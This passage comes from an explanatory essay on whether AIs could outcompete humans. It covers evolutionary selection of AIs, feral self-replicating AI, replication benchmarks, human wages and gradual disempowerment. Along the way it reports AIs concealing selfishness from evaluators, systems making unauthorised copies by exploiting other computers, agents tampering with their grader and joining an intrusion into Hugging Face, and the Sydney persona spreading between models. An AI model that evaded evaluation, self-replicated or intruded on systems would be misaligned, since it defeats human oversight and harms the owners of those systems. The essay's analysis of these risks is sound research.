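The equations are simpler than nature, where coexistence can last if the environment keeps changing before one competitor has excluded the other. Chance also affects the outcome. In the simulations for *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, identical set-ups with different random seeds led to outcomes ranging from exclusion within one season to coexistence for more than a million generations. *Species competition* (2008) adds that the equations themselves allow species with very similar needs to coexist in some cases, although many biologists believe such species must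 exclude one another.

### Whether humans and AIs share a niche

A species' niche is the set of resources and conditions it needs to live. People need food, fresh water and a mild climate, while AIs need chips, electricity, cooling and space for their machines. These needs can conflict even though AIs don't eat, because a field can hold wheat or solar panels, and a river can irrigate crops or cool a data centre. This is how people starve in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.

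AIs could also run in many places where people could not live, such as deserts and orbit. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, this can make things worse for people, even though it gives AIs somewhere else to go. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* considers a population that feeds on only a subset of its competitor's resources. The generalist wins because it always has something else to live on, while the specialist faces competition for everything it eats. Similarly, AIs with solar farms in the Sahara and in orbit could keep expanding into France, and the people there could not move to the AIs' other habitats.

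If deserts or space were cheaper for AIs to use than farmland, the coefficient a might stay near zero for a very long time. A law reserving farmland for food would also lower the coefficient for as long as someone enforced it.

Researchers already apply these equations outside biology, to business competition and to technologies that replace one another. But the equations leave out trade, law and any decision by one side to spare the other. They also assume that each population only hinders the other, which describes the present poorly, since people build and repair AIs, and AIs help people produce things. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that some biologists ask whether the two might fuse into one "evolutionary individual". Competitive exclusion becomes a real prospect only once AIs no longer need people.

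### Breeding or blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but think this tells us little about what AIs will be like. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill dogs that attack humans or prevent those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions by using a broad sense of natural selection to show that it applies to AIs, then drawing conclusions that follow only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants spread.

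They distinguish domestication from blind evolution by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI companies decide which models to build, release and retire. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival systems and redesign whole products at once, whereas natural selection typically works through small changes that pass from parent to offspring.

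Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. An army could breed AIs to kill, much as people have bred fighting dogs, but the AIs' aggression would come from what the army wanted.

Hendrycks replies that competition between firms and between states leaves breeders little choice. He points out that AI developers have already given up transparent, rule-based programs for more capable systems that nobody fully understands. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights and regulators require them. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, expensive legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

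The comparison with aircraft works best for harms that customers suffer themselves. A plane crash kills passengers and is widely reported. An AI that quietly breaks the law for its owner harms competitors or taxpayers, and the owner may be pleased with it. Consumer choice would not select against such AIs, so that job would fall to regulators and courts. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its designers cannot see how it works.

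In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They consider the comparison between AIs and farm animals too reassuring. Breeding cows for milk or sheep for wool doesn't make them harder to control, but developers breed AIs for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what allows humans to control other species.

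Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selection by programmers have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. In an earlier paper, however, he and Friederich say that a chess program does not know what it is or how it was trained, and that developers have strong incentives to build AIs that do know such things. Chess programs are therefore weaker evidence of how obedient those AIs would remain.

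An AI that understood its situation might also realize that its breeders would select against selfishness, and hide its own. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its concealment does not explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to explain it, each generation would need to be slightly more selfish than the last without prompting the breeders to respond. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) think breeders could easily miss such a change. Evaluators of a very complex system can test only its outward behaviour, and a rare but catastrophic failure might never appear in their tests.

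### A market that bred bad arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a market rewards one trait and neglects another. The researchers gave populations of twenty AI agents sums with five-digit numbers. Every agent ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. All agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of one used by one of the five most profitable agents.

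One market charged agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another charged nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for every token, or fragment of text, that agents wrote. At the starting averages of 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens, an agent in either market would lose a little over 200 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round.

After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen to 94% in the market with fines and fallen to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, where average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. Agents that wrote out less of their working saved money but got more sums wrong. In eight of the ten runs of that market, the whole final population descended from a single founder. In a third condition, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise may be due to chance, but since accuracy did not fall, rewording the prompts does not explain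 the drop in the market that charged for tokens.

Nobody in the experiment asked for bad arithmetic, and the agents could not have been scheming, since they had no memory, received no feedback and did not know how the market paid them. The result is a reason not to rely too heavily on domestication, because breeders also get whatever traits accompany the ones they reward. It gives much less support to Hendrycks's prediction of power-seeking. Wrong sums are easy to spot, and real customers would go elsewhere if nine in ten answers were wrong. The worrying side effects are those that customers can't see, or don't mind because they harm somebody else.

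### What would make AIs feral

Boudry and Friederich call a population of AIs feral if its members copy themselves without human supervision. Blind selection would shape such a population only if the copies also differed in ways that they passed on, and competed for computing time or money without a human choosing which ones succeed. Most computer viruses copy themselves without changing, so they do not evolve. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that met all these conditions would be a grave danger.

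Small programs have evolved in this way in the laboratory. In Tierra, an artificial world inside a computer, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human direction. Parasites evolve there, including some that live on other parasites. Researchers keep such worlds sealed off from other computers.

Whether advanced AIs could live outside such an enclosure depends partly on their abilities. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests of the separate abilities an AI would need to spread by itself, such as obtaining resources and keeping its copies running. Given ten attempts, the best of five models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 when the Institute used the hardest versions. The Institute concluded that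 these models did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, it reported that success on such tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but it still considered success in real-world conditions unlikely.

Passing the tests one at a time is much easier than surviving in the wild. An AI that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. It could try again if nobody had noticed the first attempt. After succeeding, it would have to keep paying for expensive hardware while people looked for it.

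Those models are now more than a year old, and Müller and colleagues think the danger is closer. In their reply to Boudry, they cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but argue that they allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

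AIs are also starting to help design their successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. It selects one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new agent is better. Because the agents modify their own code, improvements can also make later modifications better. Müller and colleagues regard this as a step toward an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees, because success on coding tests chosen by humans largely determines which agents reproduce, and none reproduces in the wild. He is right if the criterion is who controls reproduction, although humans choose only the tests and the system designs each new agent.

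Boudry and Friederich think a superintelligence would plan its successors, since it would have no reason to leave them to chance. If an AI took charge of its own redesign in this way, blind selection would not make it selfish. But people would have lost control of its development, and their prospects would depend on what it planned.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds that regulators can use to decide when a system has become evolvable. The assessment would cover the set-up around a model as well as whether the model itself is capable or deceptive. This makes sense because a model that could never spread by itself might do so inside a system that gave it tools, money and the means to launch copies.

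### When helping people pays

Butler thought machines would treat people kindly as long as they depended on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to work out when natural selection would favor AIs that help people. They distinguish "aligned" copies of an AI, which use some of their resources to help humans, from "self-directed" copies, which use everything to reproduce. Rivals that don't help still benefit from a thriving human population, so helping humanity in general gives an AI lineage no advantage over them unless people reward the particular AIs that help.

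Copies of an AI share software and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. In the model, humans may then reward helpful copies by restoring them. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each self-directed copy becomes three in a normal year, while each aligned copy becomes two. One year in ten, on average, a fault disables every copy, and humans restore all the aligned ones and no others.

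A wholly self-directed lineage triples every year until the first bad year, when it disappears. A wholly aligned lineage doubles in normal years and keeps its size in bad ones, so its long-run growth factor is 2^0.9, or about 1.87, a year. A lineage with 30% aligned copies grows by a factor of 2.7 in normal years and shrinks to 0.3 of its size in bad ones, so its long-run growth factor is 2.7^0.9 × 0.3^0.1, or about 2.17, a year. No other mixture grows faster in the long run, so selection favours lineages in which a minority of copies are helpful.

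Now suppose that self-directed copies can partly restore themselves. In this example, the best proportion of aligned copies falls to zero once a quarter of the self-directed copies survive a fault, whether they repair themselves or people restore them by mistake. Lo and Zhao find similar thresholds in their full model, where selection favours no helpfulness at all below a certain accuracy in choosing whom to restore, or above a certain level of self-repair.

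They expect both safeguards to weaken. AIs have reason to invest in repairing themselves, and a growing number of AIs would have to share limited human help. Checking which AIs deserve help also takes effort, and because everyone shares the benefit, each person does better by leaving the job to others. Even if some helpfulness survived, it might be too little to stop the human population from declining.

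Severe penalties can also favour AIs that evade evaluation over AIs that behave well if evaluators make mistakes. Lo and Zhao mention an OpenAI test in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their activity on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 joined an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. A clumsy penalty would select for this kind of evasion, although the agents' behaviour is not evidence of evolution.

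Under the assumptions of Lo and Zhao's model, AIs that cannot restore themselves could not drive humans to extinction. As the human population shrank, people would make fewer repairs, leaving fewer AIs to do damage. A machine's ability to repair and supply itself is therefore at least as important to monitor as its intelligence.

### Whether feral AIs would win

Boudry thinks somebody will probably release self-replicating AIs, by accident or on purpose. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that such AIs would be hard to eradicate, because imperfect attempts to destroy them would leave the ones best at evading destruction, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. But he does not expect them to take over the world. He argues that hackers and security engineers have fought over computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts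 to extinction.

Parasites spare their hosts partly because most of them need living hosts. A feral AI that ran on stolen computing time would need people to keep the computers running, but one that had its own power stations and factories would be a competitor, and competitors do drive each other out. Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans wiped out several species of large mammals during the last ice age. He replies that those animals were not very clever, whereas a feral AI would have to compete with obedient AIs working for humans. People's safety would then depend on those AIs staying obedient and at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

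Feral AIs might also keep some of their ancestors' friendliness toward people. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay wrote that feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but are still more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred. The first generations of feral AIs would likewise descend from products that developers had trained to be helpful. How long their helpfulness lasted would depend on whether it made them less likely to survive and replicate, and on how many generations passed in a year.

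### A single power that could halt selection

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that unguided evolution might favour beings that had given up everything people value, such as play, art and perhaps consciousness, because these take effort and might not help anyone reproduce. He thought the only lasting way to prevent this was a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that could limit competition everywhere. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

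Hendrycks also accepts that global coordination could thwart natural selection, though he says the degree required would be unprecedented. Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institution that publicised their warning. This would be difficult when anyone can download and modify an openly released model. Boudry is less worried about many people shaping AI for different purposes. He thinks a multitude of breeders makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on selfishness, and compares them to medieval farmers and dog owners, who also bred for many purposes without central direction. But a single breed could still spread at the expense of many harmless ones.

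A coordinating power could preserve human-run firms without banning AI-run ones. In the growth example, the two sectors are about equal in year 20, and transferring roughly a tenth of the AI-run firms' output to human-run firms each year would keep them equal. Enforcing this transfer everywhere would take enormous power, and a singleton with bad aims would have no rival to restrain it. Timing also matters, because the firms on which a government would have to impose the transfer produce 9% of output in year 10 but 92% in year 30.

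## Whether human labour would still earn a living

In 1983 the economist and Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that horses had looked safe from being replaced by machines for most of the nineteenth century. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even though railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express.

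Then engines became small enough for cars and tractors. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell 88%, from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960, according to Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007). Horses could still pull a plough in 1960, but tractors did it more cheaply. Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959) cites a 1943 study from the American South in which tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half compared with mules. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) explains that an additional horse was no longer worth its feed and care. The human equivalent of feed and care is a subsistence wage, which is just enough to buy food, shelter and other necessities.

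Leontief had been comparing workers to horses since 1966, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. He seemed to be right in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10% after rising from one business cycle to the next. But the long rise in unemployment ended that year, which counts against his timing but is weak evidence about the effects of machines that nobody had yet built.

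Leontief's comparison of workers to horses holds only if machines can do every task people pay for, at a cost below what a person needs to live on, and if workers own nothing except their ability to work. Horses met both conditions, since they had essentially one job and owned nothing. People have so far moved to new jobs whenever machines replaced them in old ones, and many own houses, pensions or shares.

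### Comparative advantage

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) makes the best-known argument that people would keep their jobs even if AI became better at all of them. The argument is based on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do what it does best relative to the other things it could do. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires a secretary, because he earns more from an hour of making deals than he would save by spending that hour typing his own letters.

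Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or 10 units of care, while a human can produce 1 unit of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each unit of care, while a human gives up only 1. If an AI moves one hour from care to research, and ten humans each move an hour from research to care, total care stays the same and total research rises by 90 units. Everyone can gain from this trade, so humans should do the caring.

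This tells us which job humans would do. Their pay depends on the price of an AI hour. If anyone can buy as many AI hours as they like for 50 cents each, ten units of care cost 50 cents and one unit costs 5 cents. A human hour of care then sells for at most 5 cents. An hour of research would earn her only half a cent, so care is still her comparative advantage, but she can't live on it. In general,

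w ≤ (h/a) × p,

where w is the human hourly wage, h and a are the amounts that a human and an AI produce in an hour, and p is the price of an AI hour. For care work to pay $15 an hour in this example, an AI hour would have to cost $150.

*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same objection, that comparative advantage implies some human labour will stay valuable but implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

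Low money wages would matter less if everything else became cheap too. A worker earning 5 cents could still buy a unit of care or ten units of research, at least as much of either as she could produce for herself. But she might struggle to afford goods that AI cannot make cheaply, such as bread. If AI firms competed for farmland, the price of bread could rise while her wage stayed at 5 cents.

### Whether computing would stay scarce

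Smith expects AI hours to be expensive because computing power is limited and has many valuable uses. In his example, a gigaflop used for a medical appointment produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so it makes sense to use the AI for that and have the doctor see the patient.

This argument holds only if nobody can cheaply add more computing. If another gigaflop cost $50, a clinic could buy one, and AI would do both jobs. A human appointment is worth a fifth as much as the AI's, so it would then sell for at most $10.

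Smith answers that no amount of abundance would undermine his argument, because AI would make society richer and a richer society would bid up the price of AI. But his argument works only if something limits the supply of AI. When firms can keep producing more of something, competition pushes its price toward the cost of production, however rich the buyers are. People today are much richer than in 1900 and use far more artificial light, yet a given amount of light costs them far less.

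He points to Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Factory costs alone are weak evidence, because newer factories also produce far more computing. The world's total computing power grew about a millionfold between 1980 and the early 2020s while factories became more expensive.

When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that wages would be safe only if something limited AI without also limiting humans. Limits on energy and land would not protect wages, because people need both. He thinks horses were replaced partly because stables took up valuable urban land and horses took up their owners' time. AI's owners might likewise bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. As a precedent, he cites late nineteenth-century India, where growing cash crops for distant buyers may have worsened a famine that killed millions.

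Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. A cap tight enough to support wages directly would be expensive. In the care example, patients would pay $15 for something that AI could provide for 5 cents. Governments could achieve the same result at lower cost by letting AI do the work, taxing its owners and paying people an income. A looser limit that just reserved enough farmland and electricity for people would be much cheaper than a tight cap, and would address the more serious danger.

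### Wages once machines can do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies the question with a mathematical model. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. The model divides work into small tasks of varying complexity, and machines gradually become able to do the more complex ones.

Automation lowers wages by pushing workers into the remaining tasks, while investment in machines raises wages by making those tasks more valuable. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough and there are always more complex tasks to move to. If there is a most complex task and machines learn to do it, wages collapse. They can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

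An invented example shows why the last task matters so much. Suppose an economy has one worker and its output is 2√(xy), where x and y are the amounts done of two tasks, so it produces nothing unless both are done. Once engineers know how to use computing for a task, one unit of computing can do as much of that task as the worker.

| Stage | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
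| The worker does both tasks alone | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 units of computing do one task, the worker does the other | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Computing can do both tasks | 101 | 1 | 1% |

In the middle stage, the machines make the worker more valuable because their output is of little use without hers. A thousand units of computing would raise her wage to about 32. Once machines can also do her task, she adds only as much to output as one more unit of computing would. Her wage then falls by 90% as total output rises fivefold.

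In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what happens after that point. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can eventually do each kind of work, including physical work through machines, and that the total amount of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't have to. Energy and logistics may be bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and, he suggests, academic economics may be supplementary.

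Machines would eventually do all the bottleneck work. If only humans did one essential job, that job would hold the economy back as the supply of everything else grew. The work would become so valuable that somebody would use computing power to do it. Restrepo uses this argument to explain why comparative advantage does not leave people a protected line of work. A large enough trading partner produces both traded goods itself, and its costs set the price of each. In the 5-cent example, AI sets the price of care in this way.

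If all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output becomes

Y = A × (Q + L).

A worker earns the value of the extra output that the computing needed to replace her would produce elsewhere. Her wage stays above zero because her work frees that computing for other uses, but it stops rising as the economy grows. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than the computing to replace them would cost, since otherwise somebody would automate the job.

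Labour's share of income is L/(Q + L), where L is the computing power of all human brains and Q is that of all computers, so the share falls toward zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. At the lower brain estimate, those computers match only 100,000 people. Their computing power would need to grow about 80,000-fold, doubling just over 16 times, to match eight billion people and bring labour's share down to half. Seven more doublings would take it below 1%.

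These estimates could be far off, because AI may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job. Sam Altman, for example, said in March 2026 that data centres might have more thinking capacity than all humans by late 2028 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*).

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. In an extension of Restrepo's model, computing also does scientific research, and better technology raises the value of both human work and computing. Wages then grow at a rate of g/β and output at g(1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of computing and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing grew by 20% a year and β were 2, output would grow by 30% a year and wages by 10%. Workers' pay would double about every seven years while their contribution to output became negligible. If half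 of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in Restrepo's AGI economy the effect would be too small to notice.

### A zone without AI

Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot make total wages lower than they were before machines did any of the work. Workers could always withdraw as a group into a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they could earn more that way, competition would already have led them to do so. The table above fits this claim, because the final wage of 1 equals the wage before there were any machines, although workers had earned 10 in between. Since the claim is about total wages, some workers could still end up with less than they earned before machines.

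The argument assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. Suppose 100 farmers withdraw into such a zone and grow 100 tonnes of wheat on 100 rented plots. If data-centre operators outside bid the rent up to 1.5 tonnes a plot, the farmers owe 150 tonnes and have to leave. Farmers who own their plots can instead stop working, let the land to the operators and live on the rent.

Restrepo acknowledges this gap. He expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy too, and notes that wages and rents combined would still rise. This is less reassuring for tenants than for landowners, because tenants pay the rents. Korinek and Suh likewise find that resources in fixed supply may deepen the fall in wages. Whether workers could still live on their wages therefore depends largely on whether AI competes with them for land and energy, as it does in the competitive exclusion argument.

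Wages during the transition to this economy also depend on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if the limit is a shortage of computing power, total wages rise smoothly and workers have time to change jobs. If computing power is plentiful and automation depends on finding better algorithms, workers in an occupation can lose the extra pay their scarce skills earned as soon as someone finds a way to automate it, while those whose jobs nobody can yet automate may earn very high wages.

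### What present labour data can show

Evidence from 2026 shows some harm to young workers but no general collapse in employment. The *Canaries* study, run by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare employment across age groups and across jobs that AI can do to differing degrees. In the August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

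Total employment could rise even as the gap between groups widened, so the gap does not measure how many jobs AI has destroyed overall. Firms may also have cut junior hiring for other reasons that happened to affect the same occupations. Firms' own explanations are unreliable, since Altman says almost every company making layoffs blames AI, whether or not AI is the cause.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records. It compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes larger than about 2%. The data cover only the first two years of chatbots.

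In *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht offers further grounds for optimism. AI has sped up many individual tasks, including a coding exercise that programmers finished 56% faster with it. Yet workers receive 67% of value added in the industries that buy the most software, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. This may only mean that industries with many office workers buy a lot of software. Albrecht also cites an official forecast that the number of American software developers will grow by 17.9% between 2024 and 2034.

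None of this can settle how superintelligence would affect wages. In the table, the worker earns most just before machines learn her last task, so both an optimist and a pessimist should expect healthy wages while people can still do things that machines can't. The number of American horses and mules was still rising in 1915, years after the first cars went on sale. A fall in junior hiring wouldn't prove the pessimist right either, because workers have recovered from losing particular jobs many times before.

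### Customers who want a person

Some customers might insist on a human even if a machine could do the job. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the best reason to think human labour will not disappear soon. People go to plays and matches to see what other people can do, and they visit a bar partly for the company.

Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if there were enough computing. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows its patient thoroughly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical team because it lacked the human touch. This is persuasive for medicine, where parents want a cure, but less so for a wedding or a football match, where people come for the human participants. If customers would accept only a human in a job, no amount of computing could replace the worker, and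 Restrepo's first assumption would be false for that job.

Albrecht argues that people must spend the money they save on automated goods on something else, and that in the past they spent it on services. Services now make up about two-thirds of American consumer spending, and a larger share of the income they generate goes to workers than in manufacturing. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and much less to changes in prices. But until now a haircut or a lesson has required a human, so the figures can't show whether people want a human to provide these services or only want the services themselves.

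Albrecht describes experiments associated with the economist Alex Imas in which people valued human-made artwork 44% more when others could not have it, compared with 21% for AI-made artwork. This suggests that people find human work special, at least when it is rare. The experiments did not test whether people would keep buying human-made work if the AI version cost a hundredth as much, or whether demand for it could support billions of workers.

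Albrecht also presents the best case against his view, from Philip Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* Trammell expects AI to keep inventing products that compete for people's money and time, so that an evening at a concert would mean giving up a better evening with an AI. He compares human services to original Coca-Cola, which once had half the American soda market and now has less than a fifth, though many people still like it.

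Albrecht argues that human work would be hard to eliminate. He supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy and that labour receives at least 30% of what people spend on the rest. Labour's share of income is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it assumes that AI does not take over the remaining 15%, which Trammell disputes.

If workers receive 60% of income today, even a fall to 4.5% would reduce total wages unless the economy became about 13 times larger. That would take about 88 years at 3% annual growth, or 14 years at 20%.

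Albrecht defines the horse outcome as no demand for human labour at all, but demand for horses themselves never fell to zero. Three million horses remained in 1960, and by 2003 the number had recovered to about 9.2 million, mostly for recreation. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explicitly compares people to horses and argues that people may keep jobs in entertainment, sport and companionship, but that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. If human employment followed the same path as the horse population, about a third of jobs would survive.

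### Living on property

People could also live without wages if they owned part of the AI economy, but the poorer half of the population has seldom held more than about 5% of total wealth. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who regard ownership as a critical difference between people and horses, suggest a "robot dividend" modelled on Alaska, which invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and pays residents a yearly share. In 2014 each eligible resident received $1,884. Restrepo similarly suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

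Even a small share of a much richer economy could be worth a lot. If the economy's wealth grew fiftyfold and the poorer half kept its 5%, it would own two and a half times as much as everyone owns now. But people who live off the income from their property find it hard to keep their share. A family that spent its entire 10% return each year would have the same amount of wealth after fifty years, while owners who reinvested half of theirs would have more than eleven times as much as they started with. Like the human-run firms in the earlier growth example, the family would lose land to faster-growing rivals.

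All of this assumes that property rights last, which depends on other people's willingness to respect them. Retired people can keep their property without producing anything because courts enforce their claims, they vote in large numbers, and younger workers want the same protection when they grow old. AIs that did all the work would not expect to retire, so they would lack that last reason to protect the property of humans who no longer worked.

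AIs and the firms they ran might still respect human property to protect their own. They would need contracts and titles to trade with one another, and a government that seized one group's assets might seize another's next. This protection is weaker when the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else. In the nineteenth century, the United States took enormous areas of land from Native American nations while enforcing settlers' titles to that same land, and the settlers did not conclude that their own farms would be seized next.

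Smith worries that AIs might demand to own themselves and the equipment they run on, and that their profits would then stop going to people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply to such fears that people, unlike horses, can vote for redistribution or revolt. Voting and revolt both depend on a state that still has reasons to listen, and workers lose the leverage of a strike once nobody needs their labour. Altman conceded part of this when he said that capitalism has relied on a balance of power between labour and capital, that AI changes this balance, and that he doesn't think anyone knows what to do.

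Owners with no other source of income would also need their property rights to last a very long time. If the chance of losing them were 1% a year, about 61% of owners would still have their property after fifty years and 37% after a century. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work. In Restrepo's economy she could still find a job, but her wages might not cover food if AI had made land and energy expensive.

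People might also lose their property without any change in the law, by selling it on bad terms to AIs that understood its value far better than they did. A public fund whose shares nobody could sell would prevent this. But its beneficiaries would depend entirely on whoever controlled the fund, and would have no work or taxes to offer in return for their dividend.

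## Institutions that stop needing people

Most people today have more bargaining power than someone living on a public dividend, because governments need their taxes and employers need their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may have done more than elections or consumer choice to make institutions serve people, and that AI could remove it. They call the resulting loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.

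People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because institutions need them. A king who wants a strong army needs healthy recruits, so he has a reason to drain malarial marshes even if he doesn't care about the people who live beside them. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even governments that seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide needed people to run them.

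The argument therefore assumes that institutions serve people largely because they need them, that AI will remove most of this need, and that voting and other explicit pressure will not make up for the loss.

### Firms and their customers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. The economy is mostly people making things for one another. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who have never met her. They supply it because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because she does useful work herself. If AI did her job, she would lose her wage, and with it her influence over what other people produce.

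Firms have reasons to automate besides speed. An employer must pay social security contributions and meet safety rules for a human worker, but few such costs apply to an AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop preparing for some jobs before machines can do them. A student who thinks AI will soon do accountancy has less reason to study it, and a firm has less reason to train her. Accountants then become scarce, which gives firms another reason to automate.

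Some goods might disappear. A fertiliser factory or a rural railway needs many customers to cover its fixed costs, so it could close even if some people could still pay. Entertainment might meanwhile cost almost nothing, so someone could have unlimited virtual company but struggle to buy vegetables.

### Governments and their citizens

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and educated people were harder to rule by force. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later.

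Rulers also have to be careful with the people they recruit soldiers from, because soldiers can stand aside during a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove this restraint, and better surveillance could let officials stop a protest before it began. The law might also become harder to use. If AIs drafted and interpreted statutes, citizens and members of parliament might need one AI to explain what another had written.

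Elections could continue throughout, but it is hard to judge from history whether they would be enough to keep governments looking after people. Democracies already spend a great deal on people who will never work or fight, such as those with severe disabilities, which suggests that voters' sympathies affect spending. But those people have always lived among relatives and neighbours whose work the government needed, and no democracy has had to look after a population in which nobody was needed.

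### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Culture is the least obvious of the three cases. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and stories as things that compete to spread from person to person. Some spread because they help people, as a good recipe does. Others exploit human weaknesses, but the harm they could do has been limited until now because a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their community. If AIs can write, pass on and act on ideas by themselves, that limit no longer applies, and an ideology hostile to humans could spread without any human followers.

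In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and these posts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is a small example of how a pattern can pass from one model to another through published text, though the transfer depended largely on people, who shared the conversations because they found them entertaining.

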